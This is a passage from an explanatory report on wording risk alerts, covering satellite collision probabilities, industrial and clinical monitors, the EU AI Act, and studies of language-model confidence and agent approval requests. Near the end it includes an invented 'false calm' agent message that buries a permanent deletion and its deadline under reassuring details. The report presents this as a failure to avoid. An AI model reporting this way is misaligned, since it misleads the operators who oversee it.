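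Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond satellites. When someone expresses an estimate of an unknown quantity as a smooth probability curve, little of the curve fits inside a very narrow interval around the true value. The false statement that the value lies outside this interval will therefore nearly always get a high probability. Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would choose to ask about such an interval, but satellite operators have to, because a collision occupies only a small part of a large area of uncertainty.

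A lower threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose that two objects are heading for a direct hit. Any predicted miss distance then comes entirely from tracking errors, and the chance that it exceeds d is exp(−d²/2σ²). It follows from the formula for P that the chance of the calculated probability falling below a threshold T is:

chance of missing the collision ≈ T × 2σ²/R²

No single probability threshold gives the same protection at every level of uncertainty. With a combined radius of 10 m and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, an operator would miss about 4% of direct hits at an uncertainty of 141 m, half at 500 m, and all above 707 m. Balch and colleagues report similar results for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA had used to identify high-risk encounters. At that threshold, operators would detect 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty was 10 times the combined radius, 65%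 at 20 times, and none above about 34 times.

Hejduk and colleagues agree that a diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe, but they still recommend comparing it with the usual threshold. Moving a satellite interrupts its work and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, so they want positive evidence of danger before an operator does it. They also point out that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris that is too small to track but large enough to destroy a satellite, which they estimate is involved in about 95% of possible collisions.

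The last argument is weak, because being unable to avoid most debris is no reason to ignore a piece that an operator could avoid cheaply. Their evidence on cost is stronger. They applied two more cautious methods to past encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft. One uses the highest probability that any level of uncertainty could produce, which in the example above is 9 in 10,000. The other, which resembles the approach that Balch and colleagues favor, calls for a move unless the target circle lies outside the region that probably contains the other object. These are the numbers of poorly tracked encounters that called for a move two days beforehand:

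| Method | Encounters calling for a move |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 48 |
| Highest possible probability | 95 |
| Separation from the 95% uncertainty region | 364 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measure different things. Balch and colleagues start with a real collision and calculate the hit rate, or how often the operator would receive an alert. Hejduk and colleagues start with a low probability and ask whether it justifies a move, which depends on how many such encounters end in a collision. At an uncertainty of 2,000 m, the hit rate is zero. But if the objects' true positions are spread evenly over the area, only about 1 in 80,000 of these encounters will be a collision. An operator whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 would give up eight times as much by moving as the move could be expected to save.

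An operator who has to decide at once should therefore usually follow Hejduk and colleagues and not maneuver, if the agency has estimated the uncertainty correctly. An operator with a few days left should ask for more tracking, but a message that contains only "1 in 80,000" gives them no reason to.

Hejduk later helped to test another method. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* that the usual calculation tends to give too low a probability, because tracking errors on average make the predicted miss distance larger than the true one. Their method flags an encounter unless the data give strong evidence against a collision. In a NASA set of 76,225 encounters, it flagged all 315 with an ordinary collision probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, and 11,261 others. A less cautious setting reduced the extra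 flags to 5,010 but left out 79 of the 315. The comparison shows that an operator could not practically move for every encounter in which the data fail to rule out a collision, but it cannot show which method is more accurate, because the data contained no actual collisions.

### One in five or one in fifty

Two tracking organizations can give very different probabilities for the same encounter. On April 7, 2021, EU SST, the European Union's tracking service, reported that a dead American weather satellite and an old Soviet rocket stage would pass about 40 m apart two days later, with a 1.5% probability of collision. Within a day, it had changed its estimates to less than 10 m and more than 20%. LeoLabs, a private company, estimated 44 m and 2%, according to Live Science's *Two satellites might collide at 32,000 mph over the Arctic today*. The objects did not collide, and EU SST later estimated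 that they had passed about 10 m apart.

The European figure of 20% was a "scaled" probability, which Pérez and Laporte (2022), in *EU SST Collision Avoidance Service in Real Operation Scenarios*, define as the highest probability obtained by varying the uncertainty in each object's orbit within a realistic range. It was a worst-case figure, but Live Science reported it simply as a 20% chance of colliding. The different miss distances probably also explain some of the gap between the two estimates. The outcome is weak evidence of which estimate was better, since a miss was more likely than a collision under both.

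Neither object could maneuver, so no operator had to act on the figures. Both figures were also far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so an operator with a working satellite should have moved it in either case. A tenfold difference matters more near the threshold, where one agency might give 3 in 10,000 and another 3 in 100,000. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, warns that users may be unable to reconcile such results because analysts do not always disclose their methods.

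Some of the reasons are easy to explain. In *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025), NASA describes why its probabilities differ from those of the US Defense Department:

- NASA knows the exact size of its own satellites, while the Defense Department generally assumes 5 m for any satellite, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for debris. Doubling the combined radius quadruples the probability.
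- NASA's analysts update the orbits by hand for each close encounter. The Defense Department has a whole catalog to maintain and mostly relies on automatic updates.
- NASA recalculates when new tracking arrives, while the Defense Department usually issues new figures every eight hours or so.

People also disagree when they have identical data. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues gave six analysts from five organizations the same 30 encounters, most of them close to the usual threshold. One analyst chose to move the satellite in 17 of them and another in only one. Some analysts used the highest possible collision probability when they thought poor data had diluted the ordinary estimate. One organization had a threshold of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

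A collision warning should therefore state whether its probability is a best estimate or a worst case, and how good the tracking is. For the poorly tracked object in the earlier example, it could read: "Collision: 1 in 80,000 (best estimate). Position known only to within about 2 km, so the low probability does not show that the satellite is safe. New tracking due at 4 p.m. Decide by noon tomorrow."

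### Five limits to disclose

That message covers some of the limits that operators in other industries also need to know about. The first is **missing or old inputs**. A probability looks the same on the screen whether the readings behind it are ten seconds or ten hours old. Some systems account for bad sensors, as Vista did for the Space Shuttle, but many do not. The display should show the time of the last good reading even when there is no alert. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators might have realized that their alarm software had failed if they had seen that time stuck at 2:14 p.m.

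**Conditions outside those tested** are harder for a system to recognize. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a model for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, an independent system stops the fueling when the gas reaches about 4% of the air, which is enough to burn. The model would warn operators earlier, so they could slow the fueling or turn on ventilation. Seven neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first 10 seconds of sensor readings. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range for each forecast.

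The seven networks differ only in the random settings they started training from. If their estimates are far apart, the system flags the leak estimate as unreliable. It needs a safeguard like this because its estimates are least accurate for the most dangerous leaks. The training data included few leaks above 0.8 grams a second, and the networks severely underestimated those above 1 gram a second. The second model treats the networks' average estimate as the true leak rate, so its ranges leave out the error in that estimate. Using estimated leak rates instead of true ones raised the average forecast error from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, which is a large error because hydrogen can burn at a concentration of 4%.

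Disagreement between networks can miss bad estimates, because networks trained on the same few large leaks may all make the same mistake. Flehmig and colleagues do not report how often disagreement flagged the bad estimates. They have designed two further checks, one for missing or frozen sensor readings and one for readings unlike those in the training data, but have not yet built them. Their data came from 32 experiments and simulations in a simple open-ended channel, and no operators have tried the system.

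The third limit is **events that the system cannot detect**. *Collision avoidance*, from the German space agency DLR, reports that space agencies had cataloged more than 40,000 objects by April 2026, most of them larger than 10 cm. Most of the more than one million pieces larger than 1 cm remain undetected. After an object breaks up, agencies need time to work out where the fragments are going before they can issue warnings about them. During those hours, satellites are in more danger than usual, even if their operators receive no warnings.

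The compressor's monitor has the same limitation on a smaller scale. When it is silent, the chance of a bearing fault is about 0.05%, but this figure does not cover a leaking seal or a cracked casing, so "No bearing fault detected" is a better message than "Compressor OK".

Operators also need to know **when the estimate will next change**, so they can judge whether to wait. A satellite operator with two days left and new tracking due in six hours can usually wait. The hydrogen model, however, fixes its estimate of the leak rate after 10 seconds and keeps it for the rest of the leak, so waiting will not produce a better estimate. If the leak grows, the forecast will not account for it.

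The last item is **how to check the estimate**. A good check uses evidence that the system has not already used. For the compressor, a technician could take a reading with a separate vibration meter. Rereading the sensor that triggered the alert would reveal little, because any fault in that sensor would affect both readings. After the 2021 encounter, EU SST pointed radars at the two objects to check for a collision. Each object still appeared as a single echo, and within three hours six radars had helped to rule a collision out.

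### What belongs in the alert and what belongs in training

An operator cannot read five caveats while a bearing is breaking up. A limit belongs in the alert if it applies to this case in particular and could change what the operator does next. Facts that are true of every alert belong in training, where there is time to explain them. For the compressor, the division might be:

| Limit | In the alert or on the screen | In training |
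|---|---|---|
| Missing or old inputs | "Temperature sensor offline since 1:20 p.m." | Which sensors matter most, and what the monitor does without them |
| Untested conditions | "Speed above tested range: fault risk may be higher than shown" | The speeds and loads that the manufacturer tested |
| Undetectable events | "Bearings only" beside the normal status light | Faults that the monitor cannot detect, and how else to find them |
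| Next change | "Next reading at 2:30 p.m." | How estimates usually develop during a fault |
| Check | "Check with hand meter: 4 minutes" | How to use the meter, and how often it misses a fault |

Designers can sometimes avoid a caveat by correcting the probability. Suppose past records show that only 9% of the compressor's alerts are true when the temperature sensor is offline. The alert should then show 9%, which is easier to use than "16%, but less reliable than usual". The advice would still be to shut down, since 9% is well above the 2% threshold. Words are most useful for doubts that the designer cannot put a number on, such as what happens at an untested speed.

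A general warning such as "This system can make mistakes" soon becomes useless if it appears on every message, because it cannot help an operator decide which alerts to question.

Explaining a system's weaknesses can even make people rely on it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted, perhaps because an error seems less worrying when its cause is known.

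This is a good reason to explain errors to operators who would otherwise abandon a useful system. But a trainer who explains why the compressor's monitor gives false alerts should also tell operators how often they occur and let them practice on cases where the monitor is wrong. Otherwise, operators may feel they understand the monitor without being any better at noticing its mistakes.

An alert that states a limit of the system should also tell the operator what to do. "Leak estimate unreliable" leaves the operator to decide whether to do more or less than usual, so "Leak may be larger than shown. Start ventilation now." is better. Flehmig and colleagues recommend acting when the forecast for a hydrogen leak is very uncertain, while Hejduk and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice for satellites. The advice differs because turning on a fan is easy and hydrogen is already leaking, whereas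 moving a satellite is expensive and the other object will almost certainly miss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, will soon require some of this disclosure. Two of its articles deal with what users of "high-risk" systems need to know.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to supply instructions to the organization that uses the system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where relevant, they must also specify the input data and help users interpret the output.

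Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

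Neither article applies to these systems yet. The original date for many of them was August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2028. The requirements remain largely the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers them excessive and argues that the amendment mainly provided more time.

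Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires designers to put a probability in an alert, and most of the information required under Article 13 goes into a manual that an operator may never open. The maker of the compressor's monitor might satisfy the accuracy requirement by printing its 95% hit rate and 95% correct rejection rate in the manual. Article 14 gives a stronger reason to show "16 in 100 alerts like this are real" on the screen, because an operator who knows only the 95% figures could easily misinterpret the alert.

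## Risk messages from language models and AI agents

The maker of the compressor's monitor can write "16 in 100 alerts like this are real" once, check the figure against past shifts, and print the same words every time. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a new message for each case. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also take actions such as deleting a file or ordering a part. A newly written message can describe an unusual fault that no designer wrote an alert for. But its wording, length and tone affect how certain it sounds, and nobody has tested it before the operator reads it.

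### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Each of 301 participants in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now several generations old.

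The researchers also measured the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to each answer letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which the models answered correctly only about half the time. Participants could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations did not convey.

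In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest used about nine words to give only the answer and the level of certainty. Participants' estimates rose with both the stated certainty and the length of the explanation. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

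Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its confidence more accurately by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. With these responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Few participants knew the subjects, and when they changed the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to a plant operator who can order an inspection than it was to these participants.

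Length can be especially misleading in alerts. If a model writes three paragraphs about a slightly warm pump and one line about a failing bearing, the operator may think the pump's problem is better established. A designer can reduce this risk by making the model fill in a fixed template with the event, its likelihood, the time left and the first action, and by putting any longer explanation behind a link.

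### Probabilities that don't match the record

A template still needs a probability, and a model's figure may be badly wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model must find it among 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probability it gave to its choice, measured in the same way as for the answer letters, averaged 97%.

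The researchers then asked the model to divide its confidence among all the pieces. Its average confidence in the chosen piece fell to 55%, close to the true success rate. But the new figures separated right choices from wrong ones only about as well as the original probabilities had. Given one right choice and one wrong one, the new figure was higher for the right choice 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. An operator who saw "55%" on nearly every message would learn how often the model was right overall but little about which messages to check.

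The model's uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague, but it hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, even though wrong choices increased from 19% to 50%. When the model changed its choice, it usually switched to a lookalike and remained almost as confident. In a plant, an agent could confuse two similar pumps in the same way, and its stated confidence would give the operator little warning.

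### What "unlikely" means to a model

Many models use probability words instead of numbers, and people disagree about what those words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, 10 times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. There was weak evidence that the models overrated negative words such as "unlikely" slightly more than positive ones.

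The probability a model assigns to an expression can also depend on the statement it accompanies. Petridis and colleagues report a finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign the same expression a higher probability when they rate the statement as true. People do this too, but much less. This can distort an agent's summaries of other people's reports. If a technician writes that a bearing fault is "unlikely", the agent might turn this into 15% or 35% depending on its own estimate of the fault's probability, and the operator would take that number for the technician's view. An agent should therefore pass on the original words or number unchanged and give any estimate of its own separately.

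A word can be informative even if a model uses it differently than people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled average human ratings for 115 expressions and used them to score the wording of two models' answers. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the scores did worse than chance.

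They then replaced the human ratings with values learned from each model's record. Their method adjusts the number attached to each expression until the numbers best predict which answers are correct. It also keeps the numbers for expressions with similar meanings close together, so that rare expressions don't get extreme values. A plant could do something simpler with its logs. If faults that an agent calls "likely" turn out to be real 40% of the time, the software can print "40 in 100" instead of the word, which the operator would otherwise read in its ordinary sense.

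### Training a model to hedge

Another approach is to change what the model writes. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose words that match how consistently they answer a question. The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 10 times.
2. For each answer, count how many of the other nine contradict it. The confidence is the share that do not.
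3. Look up a word for that confidence in a table based on studies of people.
4. Have another model rewrite the answer to include the word.
5. Repeat this for thousands of questions, then train the original model on the rewritten answers.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which part is making a compressor vibrate, and it answers "the bearing" seven times and "the coupling" three times. Each "bearing" answer matches six of the other nine, so its confidence is 67% and the training text calls it "likely". Each "coupling" answer matches two of the other nine, so its confidence is 22% and the training text calls it "unlikely". After training, the model includes the hedge in a single answer, without generating the other nine.

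Eikema and colleagues measured how well wording matched consistency, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. One model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and the share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

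The method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, not how accurate. A model that gives the same wrong answer 10 times out of 10 will learn to label it "certain". The word table is also unsuitable for alerts because it labels probabilities up to 10% "impossible" and those of 10–20% "almost impossible". The compressor's 16% chance of a bearing fault would be "almost impossible", even though it justifies a shutdown. The researchers found that the method also works with numbers, which would avoid this problem.

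### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

One answer can contain several claims, some much better supported than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show where the uncertainty lies. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. Everyone read the same answers, but the 48 people in each group saw the uncertainty in a different form:

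- **No marking:** the answer alone.
- **Words:** a red background that was darker for words the model had found less probable.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each.
- **Whole answer:** one bar showing the overall uncertainty.

| Marking | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
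| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |

None of the markings significantly changed accuracy. Marking words made people agree with the model more often, possibly because the unmarked words looked verified. There was no sign that the increase was limited to the model's correct answers. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because a model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" but assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

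Marking the reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers, but they also checked less, searching the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for the group without marking, and following fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Relying on the diagram in this way would be dangerous for an operator, because its percentages came from the same model as the answer.

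The forms of marking in the experiment used different measures of uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences. The researchers also deliberately kept cases where the model was confident and wrong, as real models often are, so more accurate markings might have helped.

### Hedged reports in a joint task

The puzzle study shows how much a hedge's accuracy matters. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of games in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece and reported back. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions, who knew what the finished puzzle should look like but usually couldn't see the model's board. They decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the moves were correct.

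| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages often just repeated the person's instruction, and participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. An exact description helped because participants could compare it with the piece they had wanted. Similarly, if an agent reports "closed valve V-12 on the east line", an operator can check that it was the intended valve, which they can't do from "closed the valve as requested".

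Well-placed hedges made participants accept even fewer wrong moves, about as few as people who could see the board. But the researchers had placed these hedges using the correct answers, which a real agent wouldn't have. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong moves. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, this was little better than placing them at random. Participants accepted only 49% of the correct moves that had a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had none.

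Poelitz and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that such hedges can do more harm than good. The acceptance rates imply about 44 wrong decisions per 100 moves with descriptions alone and 46 with the model's own hedges, and the differences between these two groups were not statistically significant. The hedges led people to accept fewer wrong moves and reject more correct ones, which might be worthwhile if wrong moves had serious consequences. But if an agent is usually right, its hedges would make people needlessly doubt many more correct actions, so its designer should test whether the hedges predict errors before showing them to anyone.

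### When an agent should ask

An agent can also stop and ask for clarification, but the models in the puzzle study rarely did. When they worked from images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5 timed its questions fairly well, asking about twice as often on turns where the original player had chosen the wrong piece.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive constant permission requests from an agent stop paying attention to what they approve. They also have to follow the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, which it produces faster than anyone can read. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent may lose the skills they need to judge it. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own work, but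 approval fatigue is consistent with the cry-wolf effect in alarm studies.

The cost-loss rule needs one more term to allow for this. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × L × c > A

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, c is the chance that the person will catch the mistake, and A is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an agent is about to delete a plant's old compressor records. There is a 7.5% chance that the backup is incomplete, and replacing the lost records would cost $40,000. If the operator would catch the problem 90% of the time, asking is worth $2,700, far more than the $50 cost of interrupting. If a second copy existed and restoring it cost only $100, asking would be worth less than $7, so the agent should delete the records and log the deletion.

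Operators become less likely to catch a harmful action as approval requests accumulate. In another invented case, an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful. Ten of the 200 can't be undone, including three of the harmful ones. An operator who reviews only those 10 and catches 90% of the harmful actions among them will stop an average of 2.7 a day. An operator who reviews all 200 and catches only 20% will stop an average of 0.8. Reviewing all 200 would stop more harmful actions only if the operator caught more than 67.5% of them.

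An agent that asks too few questions leaves some risks unseen, and its own uncertainty is a weak guide to which ones. In the puzzle study, a rule that flagged every choice with above-median uncertainty would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong choices, depending on the model, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the correct ones. Designers should therefore also use triggers that ordinary software can check, such as whether an action is permanent, how much money it commits, and whether it affects equipment outside the agent's task. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents similarly calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything else the user has specified.

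To support human reviewers, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend pauses at important points, displays that help reviewers catch up with what the agent has done, rotation before they tire, and regular practice at doing the work without the agent.

### OpenAI's rules on candour

Developers try to influence these choices by writing rules for their models. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its rules, organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

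Being truthful about uncertainty means neither exaggerating a danger nor hiding it. Supporting human agency is a reason to give the operator the facts behind a decision, not just an "Approve" button. Under the Spec, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which should include whether anyone can reverse them.

General values leave a lot to the model's judgment, and OpenAI has retired much of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases. Whether a 5% risk justifies interrupting a busy operator is a difficult case because it depends on consequences that only the plant's staff know. They should therefore give the agent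 explicit rules for when to ask.

### Three messages about the same risk

Suppose that the agent with the compressor records finds the problem at 2:10 p.m. The deletion will start automatically at 3 p.m., and the agent does not have permission to pause it. Three of the plant's last 40 backups were incomplete. The number of files in the new backup is correct, but opening them all to check would take two hours. The agent could send any of these messages:

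| Type | Message |
|---|---|
| False calm | "A comprehensive review of the archive confirms that the latest backup finished on schedule and that all file counts match. This afternoon's cleanup is on track and will free up valuable storage. It is possible, though unlikely, that some files did not copy fully. Further checks are available on request." |
| False alarm | "CRITICAL: CATASTROPHIC DATA LOSS IMMINENT. Backup integrity cannot be guaranteed. Immediate action required." |
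| Better | "Pause the 3 p.m. deletion of the 2025 compressor records? The backup may be incomplete: 3 of the last 40 were. Deletion is permanent. A pause is reversible and costs $20 a day. File counts match, but the files are unopened; checking them takes 2 hours. Reply by 2:50, or the deletion will go ahead." |

Every statement in the first message is true, but the reassuring details come first and the operator never learns that the deletion is permanent or that there is a deadline. The second message would apply to almost any backup, since nobody can guarantee one completely. It omits the probability, the records affected, and the action needed. An operator who received several messages like it would soon stop reading them.

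The third message gives the operator one decision to make and enough information to make it. A 7.5% chance of losing $40,000 easily justifies a $20 pause. The 7.5% figure comes from the plant's backups, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If the plant had no such records, "chance unknown" would be better than a number the model generated without evidence. The message also specifies what will happen if nobody answers, which matters because the operator may be away from the screen.

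The plant could avoid the deadline by allowing the agent to pause deletions without asking. The agent would stop the job, start the two-hour check and report both, and the operator could reverse the pause at any time. Allowing the agent to delete the records without asking would be riskier, because a mistaken deletion would be permanent.

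## Testing risk messages before and during use

A message can be well worded and still give the wrong probability, arrive too late or lead operators to the wrong action. Designers can look for these faults first in old records, then in a live run with the messages hidden, then with operators in a simulator, and then in daily use.

### Checking the estimates against past events

The first check is for calibration. Suppose that a new version of the compressor's monitor states a probability each time it detects something unusual, and the plant has inspected the bearing after each of 560 predictions. An engineer groups the predictions by stated probability and counts the faults:

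| Stated chance of a fault | Predictions | Faults expected | Faults found | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 24 | 6% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| 45% | 40 | 18 | 10 | 25% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40% |

The low estimates are about right, but the high ones are much too high. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in the last row, though with only 20 predictions the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The engineer could make the screen show "40%" wherever the monitor calculates 80%. This correction is bound to fit the records used to derive it, so the engineer could then test it on later predictions.

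*Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish model that predicts whether an injured patient will die within 30 days. The model's original probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers worked out a correction from older cases and tested it on 1,829 newer ones. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better. For predictions made one hour after first contact, the correction lowered the score from 0.037 to 0.027.

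About 3.7% of these patients died, so assigning every patient a 3.7% risk would have scored about 0.035. The model's uncorrected probabilities were no better by this measure, although the model already ranked patients well by risk. A designer who checks only the ranking can miss this problem. Checks on patients still in hospital after a week or two were less reliable because few patients remained.

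### Running the system silently

Old records don't show whether live data will arrive on time. A silent trial can test this by running the system on live data without showing anyone its alerts. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day silent trial in the pediatric intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, the P-WIN system estimated each patient's risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube. After an alert, it gave no more for that patient for 12 hours.

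The researchers compared P-WIN with the unit's existing rule-based tool and with the staff's own twice-daily list of high-risk patients. There were 99 events among 62 of the 1,005 patients:

| | P-WIN | Existing tool | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts that were true | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Stays with an alert in which the first event was caught | 12% | 12% | 11% |

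The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, because their list also covered other risks. P-WIN gave about one alert per patient every five days. In a unit with about 96 patients, that would be roughly 20 alerts a day, about one of them true. Tweedy and colleagues suggest showing most alerts on a display and interrupting staff only for the patients at highest risk.

For the events P-WIN caught, its first alert in the preceding 24 hours came a median of 15 hours before the event. The 12-hour pause between alerts may explain much of this lead time. A patient whose risk stays high sets off an alert every 12 hours, so the earliest alert in the 24 hours before an event will come 12 to 24 hours ahead of it, or 18 hours on average, even if the alerts contain no information about timing. Tweedy and colleagues found that some patients did have alerts about every 12 hours in the three days before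 an event.

Pausing alerts after each one can also block a later alert that is more useful. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the Epic sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, the chance that a case with sepsis had a higher score than one without fell from 62% to 53%, barely better than guessing. They think that early false alerts suppressed later, more useful ones. In a silent trial, the designer can compare several pause lengths on the same patients, or test a rule that ends the pause early if the risk rises sharply.

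The Philadelphia trial also revealed technical problems. Requests for data sometimes failed, and the system then used the most recent stored readings, if it had any. In 18 runs (0.4%), the calculation took longer than the 30 minutes between predictions. Staff would need to see how old the data were before relying on the alerts.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and monitor AI, notes that there is no formal guidance for silent trials and that their methods vary widely. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can measure accuracy, reliability and delay, but not whether a system saves work or changes decisions. Measuring those effects requires a trial in which people see the messages.

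### Testing the message on operators

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested four levels of operator support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each of the 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults, and the analysis covered 87 participants. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritized alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and gave a short list of steps.

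In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the AI system reacted faster and brought the plant back to normal sooner than the third group, though they did not fail significantly less often. In the hardest scenario, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, the AI system made no clear difference. The researchers estimated each group's chance of success in that scenario with two statistical models, which disagreed about the best kind of support:

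| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritized alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and the AI system | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression seems to have treated the groups as a scale from 1 to 4, so its estimates would rise or fall steadily from one group to the next. This made it poorly suited to showing that the second group did best. But the Bayesian network's ranking is also uncertain, because each group had only 21 to 23 people. In direct comparisons, the only significant difference in failures was between ordinary and prioritized alarms (p = 0.034). The researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two could have reached significance by chance.

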